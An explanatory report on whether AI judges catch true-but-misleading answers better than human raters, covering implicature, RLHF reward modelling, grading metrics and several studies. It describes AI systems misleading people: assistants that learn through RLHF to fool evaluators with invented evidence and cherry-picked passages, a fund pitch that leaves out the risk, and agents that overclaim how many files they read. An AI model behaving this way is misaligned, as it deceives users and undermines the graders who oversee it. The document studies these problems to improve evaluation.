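# Whether AI judges detect misleading but true answers better than human raters

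## True but misleading answers and how they are graded

A true but misleading answer leads a reasonable reader to a false belief even though each of its sentences is true. AI assistants sometimes give such answers, and how often they do depends partly on how developers train them. In much of that training, a grader compares or scores an assistant's answers, and the assistant is trained to give more answers like the ones graded highly. For years most graders were people paid to say which of two answers was better. Language models, called AI judges in this role, now do a growing share of the grading. A grader that misses misleading answers can reward them, so it matters whether AI judges detect them more reliably than people do.

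*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how chatbots mislead, gives a simple example. An assistant has to pitch an investment fund. Its instructions, which the customer cannot see, state that the fund involves high risks and uses opaque strategies. When the customer asks about the fund, the assistant replies that it "has demonstrated strong returns" and leaves out the risks. If the returns really were strong, the reply is true but very likely gives the customer a false picture of the fund.

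### What a true sentence can convey

The standard account of how true statements mislead goes back to lectures that the philosopher Paul Grice gave in 1967. Grice held that people in conversation expect one another to cooperate by following four maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs and no more (quantity), say only what they believe and have evidence for (quality), be relevant (relation), and be clear and orderly (manner). Because hearers assume that speakers roughly follow these maxims, they infer things that nobody stated. Grice called such an inference an implicature. In his best-known example, a professor writes a reference for a student who wants a philosophy post, and mentions only the student's good English and regular attendance. Readers conclude that the student is bad at philosophy, although the professor never wrote that.

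The customer reasons about the fund in the same way. The assistant evidently knows the fund, the customer thinks, and anyone advising on an investment would mention a serious risk, since risk matters to the decision as much as return does. Because the assistant mentioned none, the customer infers that there is probably none. Each step is sensible, but the fund does have a serious risk.

Grice also gave a test for separating what a speaker implies from what the speaker states, which is whether the speaker can cancel it without contradiction. "The fund has demonstrated strong returns, but it could lose half its value in a year" is consistent because the first clause only implies low risk, whereas "The fund is low-risk, but it is high-risk" is a contradiction because the speaker stated the low risk. Implicatures also depend on the setting, so a grader cannot find the fault by inspecting the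 sentence alone. The same sentence about returns would not mislead an analyst who had the risk report open and asked, "What did the fund earn over the last ten years?"

Paltering means using true statements to mislead, and omission means leaving out a fact that would change what the reader concludes. The fund answer does both, but they can occur separately. An assistant that tells someone about to invest the fund's minimum deposit without mentioning risk has omitted something important, but it hasn't paltered, because it didn't use the deposit figure to suggest anything. An assistant that tells a worried customer "every investment carries some risk" has mentioned risk but still paltered, because the remark makes a dangerous fund sound ordinary.

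Unlike both, lying and honest error involve a false sentence. The assistant would be lying if it called the fund low-risk when its instructions listed it as high-risk. It would be making an honest error if its instructions wrongly listed the fund as low-risk and it repeated this. Lying and paltering are usually thought to require an intention to deceive, and whether a language model can have one is disputed. Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by looking at which outcomes a model in effect prioritises, while some writers they discuss hold that AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense. A grader can apply a definition based on the reader's false belief without settling this dispute, using the answer, the facts and the likely reader.

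Anthropic and OpenAI have both published standards that cover more than literal falsehood. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, prohibits lies. The January 2026 version also prohibits false impressions that Claude deliberately creates through technically true statements or selective framing. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, a company post of 29 October 2026, introduced the current version of its equivalent, the Model Spec, which has five core values. One is honesty and transparency, which according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. In an earlier version, from October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), the default against misleading people covered "deliberately withholding information that would materially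 change the user's understanding", though a developer or user could override the default with explicit instructions.

### Three checks on the fund answer

Whether an assistant meets such standards depends largely on what its graders can see. A sentence-by-sentence fact check splits an answer into separate claims and looks each one up. The fund answer contains one claim, which is correct, so it scores 100%. If the assistant adds "It also carries a high risk of loss", both claims are correct and the honest answer gets the same score as the misleading one. A reply that gave the returns and disclosed the risk but got the fund's launch year wrong would score only 67%, lower than the misleading answer.

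A human preference rater typically sees the customer's question and two candidate answers, but not the seller's instructions. If one answer praises the returns and the other warns about risk, the rater cannot know that this fund deserves the warning. A rater with investing experience might distrust any pitch that doesn't mention risk, while another might take the warning for boilerplate and pick the shorter, more cheerful reply. Both raters are choosing the answer they like better, and nobody has asked them what the customer would end up believing.

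An AI judge that has the hidden facts faces an easier problem. Researchers can give it the question, the answer and the seller's instructions, and ask whether a customer who read only the answer would believe anything that the instructions contradict. The judge still has to work out that silence about risk suggests low risk, but it has the fact that makes this suggestion false. A person with the same documents and the same question would have the same advantage. If researchers give the documents only to the judge, they measure access to information more than skill. Without the documents, the judge, like the raters, can rely only on what it knows about funds in general.

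### How grades enter training

Human preference ratings enter training through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Liang and colleagues describe in three main stages. Developers first use supervised fine-tuning to teach the assistant to imitate example answers. They then collect comparisons from raters and use them to fit a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a numerical score. In the last stage, policy optimisation, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to raise its scores.

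The reward model usually turns votes into numbers with the Bradley-Terry formula. If answers A and B have rewards *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). Suppose that 70% of raters prefer the fund answer that omits the risk to the one that mentions it. The formula fits those votes when the first answer's reward is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so the assistant earns more reward by leaving out the risk. The reward model also scores answers that no rater has read, so it may reward similar omissions in answers about mortgages or medicines. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the preference pairs, but this doesn't correct the votes.

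An AI judge is a language model that a developer prompts to compare, score or flag another model's answers. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes two common formats. In single-output grading, the judge rates one answer for a property such as helpfulness, often with a yes or no. In pairwise comparison, it marks one answer as a win, a tie or a loss against another. A developer can change a judge's criteria by rewriting the prompt, whereas changing which answers a reward model scores highly normally means retraining it on new labels. Using judges instead of people to supply preference labels is called AI feedback. The labels can train a reward model, as human votes do, or the judge's score can serve directly as the reward.

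### Preferring, flagging and being misled

Researchers who study misleading answers give graders different tasks and often treat the results as interchangeable. In a preference task, the grader chooses between the fund answer and an alternative. In a flagging task, the grader decides whether the fund answer is misleading. To test whether the answer misleads the grader, researchers ask afterwards how risky the fund is, or how much the grader would invest, and compare the reply with the facts. Liang and colleagues used a version of each: satisfaction ratings from evaluators, flags from an AI judge, and the decisions evaluators made after talking to an assistant.

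Raters can perform differently when asked to flag misleading answers than when asked which reply is better. A rater who would call the fund answer misleading if asked may still prefer it in a comparison, because the wording is pleasant and the rater never thinks about risk. A judge may do the same under a general prompt about quality. Someone fully taken in by the answer will not flag it at all, because a false belief feels like any other to the person who holds it. The difference matters most for training, which mostly uses preference labels. A judge that is good at flagging misleading answers will apply that skill to these labels only if the labeling prompt also tells it to look for misleading content.

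### Detection, false alarms and agreement

Two rates measure how well a grader flags misleading answers. The detection rate is the share of misleading answers it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound answers it wrongly flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a grader that flags every answer scores 100% on both. For example, two graders might each review 100 misleading and 100 sound answers. The first flags 80 of the misleading answers and 20 of the sound ones, while the second flags 90 and 60. The second grader catches more misleading answers but is much worse at telling them from sound ones.

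False alarms make up a larger share of a grader's flags when misleading answers are rare. If 50 answers in 1,000 are misleading, a grader with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% flags 40 of the 50 misleading answers and 190 of the 950 sound ones. Only about 17% of its flags are correct, so training on them would mostly penalize sound answers.

Many graders give each answer a suspicion score, and a researcher must choose the threshold above which an answer is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The detection curve, or receiver operating characteristic curve, plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen misleading answer scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half. An area of 0.5 means the grader does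 no better than chance, and an area of 1 means it scores every misleading answer above every sound one.

Suppose three misleading answers score 9, 7 and 4, and three sound ones score 6, 3 and 2. The misleading answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the area under the ROC curve is 8/9, or 0.89. With a threshold of 5, the grader flags two of the three misleading answers and one of the three sound ones. If every score rises by 3 points, as might happen if a new prompt urged the grader to be vigilant, all six answers reach the threshold. The detection rate rises from 67% to 100% and the false-alarm rate from 33% to 100%. The area stays at 0.89 because the order of the answers is the same, so the grader is no better at telling misleading answers from sound ones.

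Chance-corrected agreement measures how far two raters agree beyond luck. Cohen's kappa is the observed agreement between two raters minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. If two raters each flag 10% of answers at random, they will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). At that rate, a raw agreement of 82% gives a kappa of 0, and 91% gives a kappa of 0.5. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters and can be used when some ratings are missing. Both measures equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The people who labelled paltering and related faults for Liang and colleagues reached alphas of only 0.03 to 0.18, which shows that raters may agree very little on what counts as one of these faults.

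### Why agreement with people cannot show that a judge is better

Guerdan and colleagues explain that evaluators usually validate an AI judge by collecting several human ratings for each item, merging them into one "gold" label and counting how often the judge matches it. This works well enough when people are good at the task, but it fails as a test of whether the judge is better than people, because it marks the judge wrong whenever the judge is right and the people are wrong.

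In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, 50 are misleading and 50 are sound. The human majority flags 20 of the misleading answers and 5 of the sound ones. Judge X copies the human labels. Judge Y flags everything the humans flagged plus 25 misleading answers they missed. Judge Z flags everything the humans flagged plus another 25 sound answers.

| Grader | Misleading flagged (of 50) | Sound flagged (of 50) | Agreement with human labels | Kappa | Correct |
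|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 20 | 5 | – | – | 65% |
| Judge X | 20 | 5 | 100% | 1.0 | 65% |
| Judge Y | 45 | 5 | 75% | 0.5 | 90% |
| Judge Z | 20 | 30 | 75% | 0.5 | 40% |

Y is a far better judge than the human raters and Z is far worse, but both get the same mediocre score when measured against the human labels, and X gets the best score. No statistic that uses only the totals in the two agreement columns can distinguish Y from Z. Adding more raters would not help either if they all lack the same fact about the fund.

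Human labels can also go wrong when raters have all the facts. A rater may reasonably think the fund answer would mislead a novice but not a professional, which makes both "misleading" and "not misleading" defensible. Suppose that three raters out of ten think only "misleading" fits, three think only "not misleading" fits, and four accept both. If the form allows only one choice and those four choose "not misleading", that becomes the gold label by seven to three. If they choose "misleading", that becomes the gold label by the same margin, though nobody's opinion of the answer has changed.

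Guerdan and colleagues studied this effect in 11 rating tasks with 8 commercial models. Judges selected by the usual forced-choice method performed up to 30% worse than judges selected by letting raters tick every option they found reasonable. In a task on toxic comments, Mistral Small was the best judge by the tick-every-option standard but came second from last under forced choice. Where raters must choose one option, adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions for its use recovers the lost information. The correction deals with ambiguous questions, but it cannot supply a fact the raters never had, and its target is still a high-quality human rating.

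To compare AI judges with people, researchers therefore need items whose right answer they know before any grader reads them. For the fund, they would start from the full record and write two replies of similar length and tone. The first would give the returns and a harmless detail such as the launch date, and the second would give the returns and the risk. A separate group of readers would then say how risky they think the fund is. If readers of the first reply call the fund safe and readers of the second do not, the researchers can label the first reply misleading based on its observed effect, without relying on any grader's opinion.

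The collection also needs sound answers with harmless omissions, such as a reply about risk that does not name the fund's manager. All answers leave something out, and without these items a judge could score perfectly by flagging every gap it noticed. Human raters and AI judges must work from the same documents and answer the same question, and the study must report both detection and false-alarm rates for each. Omissions that writers plant may still be easier to spot than those that assistants produce unprompted. Results from planted omissions are therefore better evidence of which grader is stronger than of how many misleading answers either would catch in everyday use.

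## The case for AI judges, the case against, and the case for using both

Some researchers want AI judges to replace human raters in grading AI answers. Critics reply that AI judges inherit the raters' faults and are no better at noticing when an answer gives a false impression. Others want to use both human raters and AI judges. Much of the evidence for all three positions concerns answers that contain false statements, so it bears only indirectly on answers that mislead with true ones.

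### The case for AI judges

Advocates of AI judges begin with human raters' working conditions. According to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*, contractors sometimes had as little as three minutes to grade each answer from Bard, as Google's chatbot was then called. Raters also often lack the relevant facts. In late 2024 Android Authority reported that GlobalLogic, whose contractors rate answers from Google's Gemini, had stopped telling them to skip questions outside their expertise. The company now asked them to rate the parts they understood and note their lack of knowledge.

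A rater in this position has to judge an answer largely by how it sounds. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people overlooked subtle errors and approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. A hurried rater would probably rate the fund pitch that praises the returns and omits the risk highly, since it is upbeat and nothing in it is wrong.

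A developer can give an AI judge a written definition of the fault, the facts that the answer left out, and as much material to read as the task needs. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) uses this design to examine whether AI agents exaggerate how many files they have read. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, receives the agent's report and a computed list of the files whose content the agent saw and those it missed. If the agent missed some files, the judge decides whether the report falsely claims a full reading, admits the gap, or doesn't mention it. The study counts false claims and unmentioned gaps as misleading. If a report didn't mention a gap, a rater who saw only that report could not tell whether the agent had read every file.

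*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) criticizes AI judges but also collects statements from their advocates. Zheng and colleagues proposed GPT-4 "as a surrogate for humans", and Gilardi and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT "may already be a superior approach compared to crowd annotations". Other advocates stress cost and scale.

Developers could give raters the same definition, documents and time, but raters' time is expensive. HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, has 160,800 training pairs. At fifteen minutes per pair, labeling the set once would take about 40,000 hours, or about twenty years of full-time work for one person.

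### Evaluators who approved wrong answers

Wen and colleagues ran the experiment on which this view was founded. It is now of historical interest, because it used models far weaker than today's and later researchers found serious problems in its set-up.

The question-answering task used passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), each with a question and two possible answers. The assistant, a version of Llama-2-7B, chose an answer and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but most people would need about 15 minutes to read it all. In the programming task, a version of Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote Python solutions to difficult problems. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.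 Whether a program was actually correct was determined by a much larger set of tests, averaging 34 per problem.

For question answering, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Instead, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests.

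| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' errors, before and after training | False approvals, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

False approvals are the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct. In the first row, evaluators caught 59% of wrong answers before training and 35% afterwards. The assistants barely improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points in the Chatbot Arena run, and cites this result to support a theory that flawed rewards can cause abrupt changes in behaviour.

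Evaluators put in at least as much effort after the models were trained, using their full three minutes on the questions and writing slightly more tests for the programs. The trained assistant invented more convincing evidence, picked out supportive fragments of the passage and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests but failed many tests in the full set. Picking out real fragments is close to paltering, though here the assistant used them to support false answers.

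Wen and colleagues also trained assistants on actual correctness, rewarding an answer only if it matched the answer key and a program only if it passed every test. They then repeated the human evaluation on 160 of the original 250 questions. This time correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and false approvals increased much less than before. On the reading questions, evaluators often chose "unsure", because nothing in training had rewarded the assistant for sounding convincing. This suggests that the grades used in the original training caused most of the increase in false approvals. But an answer key is a much better grader than any AI judge, so the result supports using AI judges only to the extent that their verdicts come close to the key.

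### What later work found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found from the experiment's code that neither reward model received the passage. Each scored an argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, so it could reward plausibility but could not check the answer. The code also cut the assistant's passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the right answer. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the assistant gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

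They then repeated the Chatbot Arena run with the full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and reward and correctness rose together. When they restored the missing-text problem but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance. Even then, correctness did not fall as reward rose, so the original pattern depended partly on the older set-up. They did not repeat the human study, the other question-answering condition or the programming training, although about a third of the programming prompts were also cut short.

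Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, since real raters cannot check long documents. They had not mentioned this in their paper, which presented the training as standard practice. Chandna and colleagues still think that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. But they object that the experiment shows little about how strong the incentive is in ordinary training with paid raters.

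The corrected account supports a narrower argument for AI judges. An assistant may learn to persuade when its grader cannot check the facts, but a language model without the facts has no advantage over a person. The reward models in the original experiment were also language models, and giving the grader the passage was a large part of the fix.

Liang and colleagues provide more direct evidence on misleading truths. After they trained an assistant on human feedback, more than 80% of its replies received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase over the untrained version. In their shopping scenarios, paltering, empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims also became more common. However, an AI judge counted these faults, and the people who labelled the same faults agreed with one another only slightly. The study therefore suggests that satisfaction and misleading speech can rise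 together, but it cannot show that the judge recognised misleading speech better than people would.

### The case against AI judges

Even if advocates are right about hurried raters, critics doubt that AI judges avoid the same problem. A reward model learns whatever faults the raters' votes contain. Prompted judges depend less directly on any particular set of votes, but developers usually tune the underlying models on human preferences too. AI judges may also share people's tendency to believe a good story. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) kept the candidate answers fixed, changed only the accompanying explanations, and found that plausible explanations swayed the judges.

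Critics also object to how researchers validate AI judges. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, early work relied on convergent validity, the assumption that a new measure is sound if it correlates with an established measure of the same thing, in this case human judgement. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) also takes this approach, rating 54 judges by their agreement with expert annotators on 1,994 samples. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that such human judgements are often unreliable themselves, because researchers define their criteria loosely and annotators interpret them differently.

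AI judges and the human raters they are compared with may work from different instructions, as happened with SummEval, a set of human-rated news summaries that researchers often use to validate AI judges. The original annotators rated the fluency of five summaries side by side on a scale of 1 to 5. Of three later studies with AI judges, one used its own definition of fluency and a scale of 1 to 3. Another used the original definition but wrongly treated poor fluency as "disfluency", a term for halting speech, and the third gave no definition. A high correlation between the judge's scores and the annotators' scores in such a study does not establish that they measured the same quality.

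Disagreement between an AI judge and a human rater can be just as hard to interpret. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that a human annotator had accepted as supported. The researchers think the judge applied a stricter standard for overstatement in borderline cases. All 12 lower the judge's agreement score, even if some of the claims were overstated.

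Checking AI judges against each other does not solve the problem either. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three AI judges with three human annotators on legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The judges' scores agreed with one another far more than the annotators' scores did, but they shared a pattern that the annotators' scores lacked. The study concludes that "reliability is not validity" and warns against using a judge as a drop-in substitute for people.

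These objections weaken the usual evidence for judges without showing that judges are worse than raters.

### Labels with no settled opinion behind them

Some researchers question whether preference labels record preferences. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and they call such answers non-attitudes. Philip Converse found in 1964 that when people answered the same political question months apart, their two answers often had little relation to each other. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the labels used to train AI are also non-attitudes, or are opinions the annotator made up on the spot.

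Human annotators can be inconsistent when they rate very similar items. When the same annotator rated two such items, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a roughly 100-point scale in 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in the PRISM dataset and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. One annotator scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for instructions to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 for harm in one wording and 0 in another.

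Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange. They attributed 25 (57%) to non-attitudes, 14 to opinions constructed on the spot, four to task errors and one to a real but unsettled opinion. The 57% covers only these inconsistent cases, so it does not show that most preference labels reflect non-attitudes.

In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators also gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half, a bias that simple averaging would not correct. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

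Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness alone does not explain why annotators were inconsistent, because the inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with the content and wording of the items. They accept that more elaborate statistical models of noise could help, but argue that a label with no opinion behind it needs different treatment from one that reflects a weak opinion. Nobody has yet shown that filtering labels with the researchers' tests produces a better reward model.

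Ghafouri and colleagues extend their argument to AI judges, because these are usually built and tested on the same assumption, that a human rating measures something stable. Labels that record what readers believe after reading an answer would largely avoid this problem, since they do not depend on anyone's preferences.

### Choice blindness in people and models

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has swapped your choice for another. In the classic experiments, people picked the more attractive of two faces, the experimenter secretly switched the photographs, and many people then defended the face they hadn't picked. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran the same test on people comparing AI answers, and then a version of it on AI judges.

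Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers. After four of the comparisons, they saw the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and had to explain why it was better. Participants objected in 18 of 200 cases, so 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Thirty-nine people missed all four. In one example, a participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then saw the rejected answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

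The 91% is not an error rate for preference labels, because in ordinary labeling nobody swaps the answers and the system stores the original click. The experiment's page also showed only one answer, whereas many labeling tools keep both visible. In about a third of the cases, people's explanations still described the answer they had really chosen, which suggests they partly remembered it. The experiment does show that many raters are weakly enough committed to their choices to defend the opposite one, and that a written justification is weak evidence that a rater thought the choice through.

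Wu ran a similar test on fifteen AI judges from eight providers, mostly smaller or older models such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. Each judge chose between two answers and gave its reasons. Wu then thanked it for preferring the answer it had rejected and asked it to elaborate. Nine judges almost always corrected the mistake, accepting it at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time.

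That comparison favours the judges, but a judge could pass by looking up what it had just written. Wu therefore repeated the test with judges that had given only a letter, without reasons, in the first round. Removing the reasons made a significant difference for only four of the fifteen judges, so most did not depend on their earlier explanations to keep track of a choice. Six remained nearly perfect, and one showed the opposite pattern. Blindness rose most in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%, and Wu is describing this case when he or she summarises the result as a rise from near zero to over 50%.

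Social pressure had a much broader effect. Wu correctly told each judge which answer it had chosen, but added that the other answer was much better and that the judge should reconsider. Judges usually changed their verdicts, at a median rate of 91.4% across the thirteen models with usable data. A judge that labels data in bulk will not normally face an argumentative user, but the finding still counts against the idea that a model's verdict reflects a firmer conviction than a person's.

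In a third experiment, Wu reversed some of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the result. Reversing 10% of labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on clean test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. The average gap in reward between better and worse answers shrank much faster, halving when 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

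The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain why accuracy doesn't reveal the damage. When 70% of raters preferred the fund answer that omitted the risk, its reward advantage was 0.85. If someone reverses a random 20% of the votes, that share falls to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%, and the advantage falls to 0.49. The same answer still wins, so a test that checks only the winner doesn't detect the damage. Reversals do more harm among close pairs, where a few can change the winner. When Wu concentrated 30% corruption on the closest pairs, almost none of the reward signal remained.

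Random reversals are in some ways less harmful than errors that raters share. If the same omission misleads most raters, the misleading answer wins the vote. Test labels from similar raters would contain the same mistake, so measured accuracy could still look excellent.

### Judges that apply rules literally

The objection most specific to misleading truths is that AI judges check whether an answer's claims are true when they should check the impression it leaves. Suppose a judge's guidelines tell it to fail any answer that makes a false claim about a fund's risk. A judge that applies this rule literally will pass an answer that never mentions risk, even if it writes in its explanation that the answer didn't address the customer's concern.

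Missing answers that mislead by omission lowers the failure rate a judge reports. If 20 of 100 answers contain a false statement about risk and another 30 mislead by not mentioning the risk, a literal judge reports a failure rate of 20% when the true rate is 50%. As long as it raises no false alarms, the true rate is at least as high as the one it reports. A judge that follows the rule's purpose may instead fail answers for harmless omissions and report too high a rate. Averaging several literal judges would not help, since they would all miss the same 30 answers.

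A developer can add a rule that the judge should check for missing risks, but the next answer may omit fees or a conflict of interest. No list of rules will cover every fact that could matter to every reader, so at some point the judge has to work out for itself what a reader would conclude.

Early evidence suggests that AI judges may miss misleading answers even when asked directly whether a reader would be misled. *FACTWASH* (2026) studies AI systems that turn hearsay into plain fact when they save notes from conversations. Researchers asked an AI judge the same question that their human labeller had answered, which was whether each note would mislead someone who read it later. On real notes, the judge missed 14 of the 20 that the labeller had flagged. Its explanation for the misses was that the note captured "the core fact". A stronger model did better but still did not match the labeller.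 The study tried only one wording of the question and two models, and the judge was much better on deliberately tricky phrasing. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) likewise found that judges underused the verdict their instructions reserved for claims that were literally true but left out important context.

### The case for using both

Other researchers argue for using both people and models. They assume that people and models make different mistakes, and that there is some way to tell in advance whose verdict to trust on a given item. If both assumptions hold, a system that picks the right grader for each item will beat either grader alone.

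Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), proposes combining human and AI ratings and giving raters AI assistance. It warns that a persuasive explanation may lead raters simply to defer to the assistant. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, most of them researchers at the company, tested a combined approach on a fact-checking task by sending people the cases where the AI was least confident. This achieved 89.3% accuracy, against 87.7% for the AI alone.

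*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) gives good support for the first premise. On 3,957 items from eight safety-related tests, small groups of people were right 62.5% of the time and an AI model 65.3%. Both were right on 49.8% of items, only the people on 12.7%, only the model on 15.5%, and neither on 22.0%. A method that always chose the right answer when either had it would therefore score 78.0%, which is 12.7 points above the model alone. The people's contribution was relatively large on tests of deception. Errors also overlapped less between people and a model than between two models, so adding people would help more than adding a second model.

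The second premise has less support. On average, the methods Shi and colleagues tried for choosing between the two verdicts improved little on the better single source. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found less room for improvement. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items, and a simple combination of the two gained 0.4 points over AI alone.

Choosing a grader may be especially hard when answers are true but misleading. An AI judge that checks only literal truth could be very confident that the fund answer contains no false claim, so a system that consults people only when the judge is unsure would never send them that answer.

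### Where the three positions part

Experiments can resolve much of the disagreement. Advocates of AI judges expect them to detect more misleading answers than human raters who have the same question and documents, without raising more false alarms. If the raters do just as well under those conditions, a developer could get similar labels by paying people to read the documents.

Critics predict that AI judges will approve misleading answers if each claim passes a fact check, even when the prompt asks what a reader would believe. The two sides also disagree about how much style influences AI judges. If confidence, length or a plausible explanation sways them as much as it sways people, patience and a written definition of "misleading" will not protect them from a well-written answer.

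The case for using both human raters and AI judges depends on how often they miss the same misleading answers, and on whether there is a way to tell in advance which of them is right. The case is weaker if AI judges catch nearly everything that human raters catch. If several AI judges miss the same answers, human raters become more useful, even if they are less accurate on average.

All three positions also need evidence from training. A judge may perform well on a fixed collection of answers but worse once an assistant has learned to write answers it rates highly. Finding out whether this happens requires training assistants on judges' labels and then measuring what readers of the new answers believe.

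## Direct comparisons of people and models on misleading text

A few researchers have given people and language models the same or similar misleading text, but rarely the same task. Most of them treated the people's verdicts as the right answers, so a model could match the people but never outperform them. The main exception is in medicine, where researchers had already written matched pairs of misleading and neutral texts and tested experts on them.

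### Spin in medical abstracts

Medical researchers use the word "spin" for reporting that makes a treatment look better than the trial's results justify. When a trial finds no significant effect on its main outcome, its authors may dwell on a secondary outcome or on a group of patients who did better. The abstract can mislead even when every number in it is accurate. Some spun abstracts also draw conclusions that the data do not support, so spin only partly overlaps with true but misleading answers.

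In 2014 Isabelle Boutron and colleagues collected 30 spun abstracts of cancer trials that had found no significant effect on their main outcome. They rewrote each abstract without the spin, kept it within 25 words of the original length, and replaced the drugs' names with labels such as "treatment A". In one trial, patients' cancers progressed at about the same rate on both treatments. The original abstract concludes that treatment A was "at least as effective" as the comparator, and the rewritten one concludes that it "was not more effective". The rewritten version also gives the deaths in each group, which the original leaves out, so the two differ slightly in content as well as tone.

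In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave all 60 abstracts to 22 language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several models trained on medical text. The models had to judge whether each abstract contained spin, rate the treatment and the trial, and rewrite the abstract for a ten-year-old.

In the first task, the models were given a definition of spin and asked to answer yes or no to whether each abstract contained it. They were right 67% of the time on average. Because half the abstracts contained spin, this means the models reported spin 34 percentage points more often in abstracts that had it than in those that didn't. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 58 of the 60 abstracts correct (97%), while a few models gave the same answer every time and scored about 50%. Medical training did not help, as the specialist models averaged 63% and comparable general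 models 64%.

For the second task the models answered the questions that Boutron's experts had answered in 2014. The most important was how likely treatment A was to benefit patients, on a scale from 0 to 10. Yun and colleagues fitted a simple regression for each model:

rating = β₀ + β₁ × spin

Here "spin" is 1 for a spun abstract and 0 for a neutral one, so β₁ is the number of points that spin adds to the average rating. It was 0.71 for the experts and averaged 3.38 for the models. All 22 models had a higher β₁ than the experts, including the six that had detected spin with more than 80% accuracy. The experts also rated the spun trials as less rigorous and less important than the neutral ones, which suggests that some experts were suspicious.

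Yun and colleagues then tried three prompts in which they defined spin and told the models to be more skeptical of any abstract that contained it.

| How the rating was obtained | Points that spin added to the benefit rating |
|---|---|
| Models, rating question only | 3.38 |
| Models, told their own earlier verdict on spin | 2.59 |
| Models, told the correct verdict on spin | 1.94 |
| Models, asked to decide about spin and then rate, in one prompt | 1.14 |
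| Human experts in 2014 | 0.71 |

The combined prompt removed about two thirds of the effect, more than telling the models the correct verdict did, but the models were still more affected than experts who had answered the plain question. For example, when asked the plain question about one pair of abstracts, GPT-4o Mini rated the treatment 7 from the spun abstract and 3 from the neutral one. With the combined prompt, it rated the treatment 4 and 2, which halved the gap.

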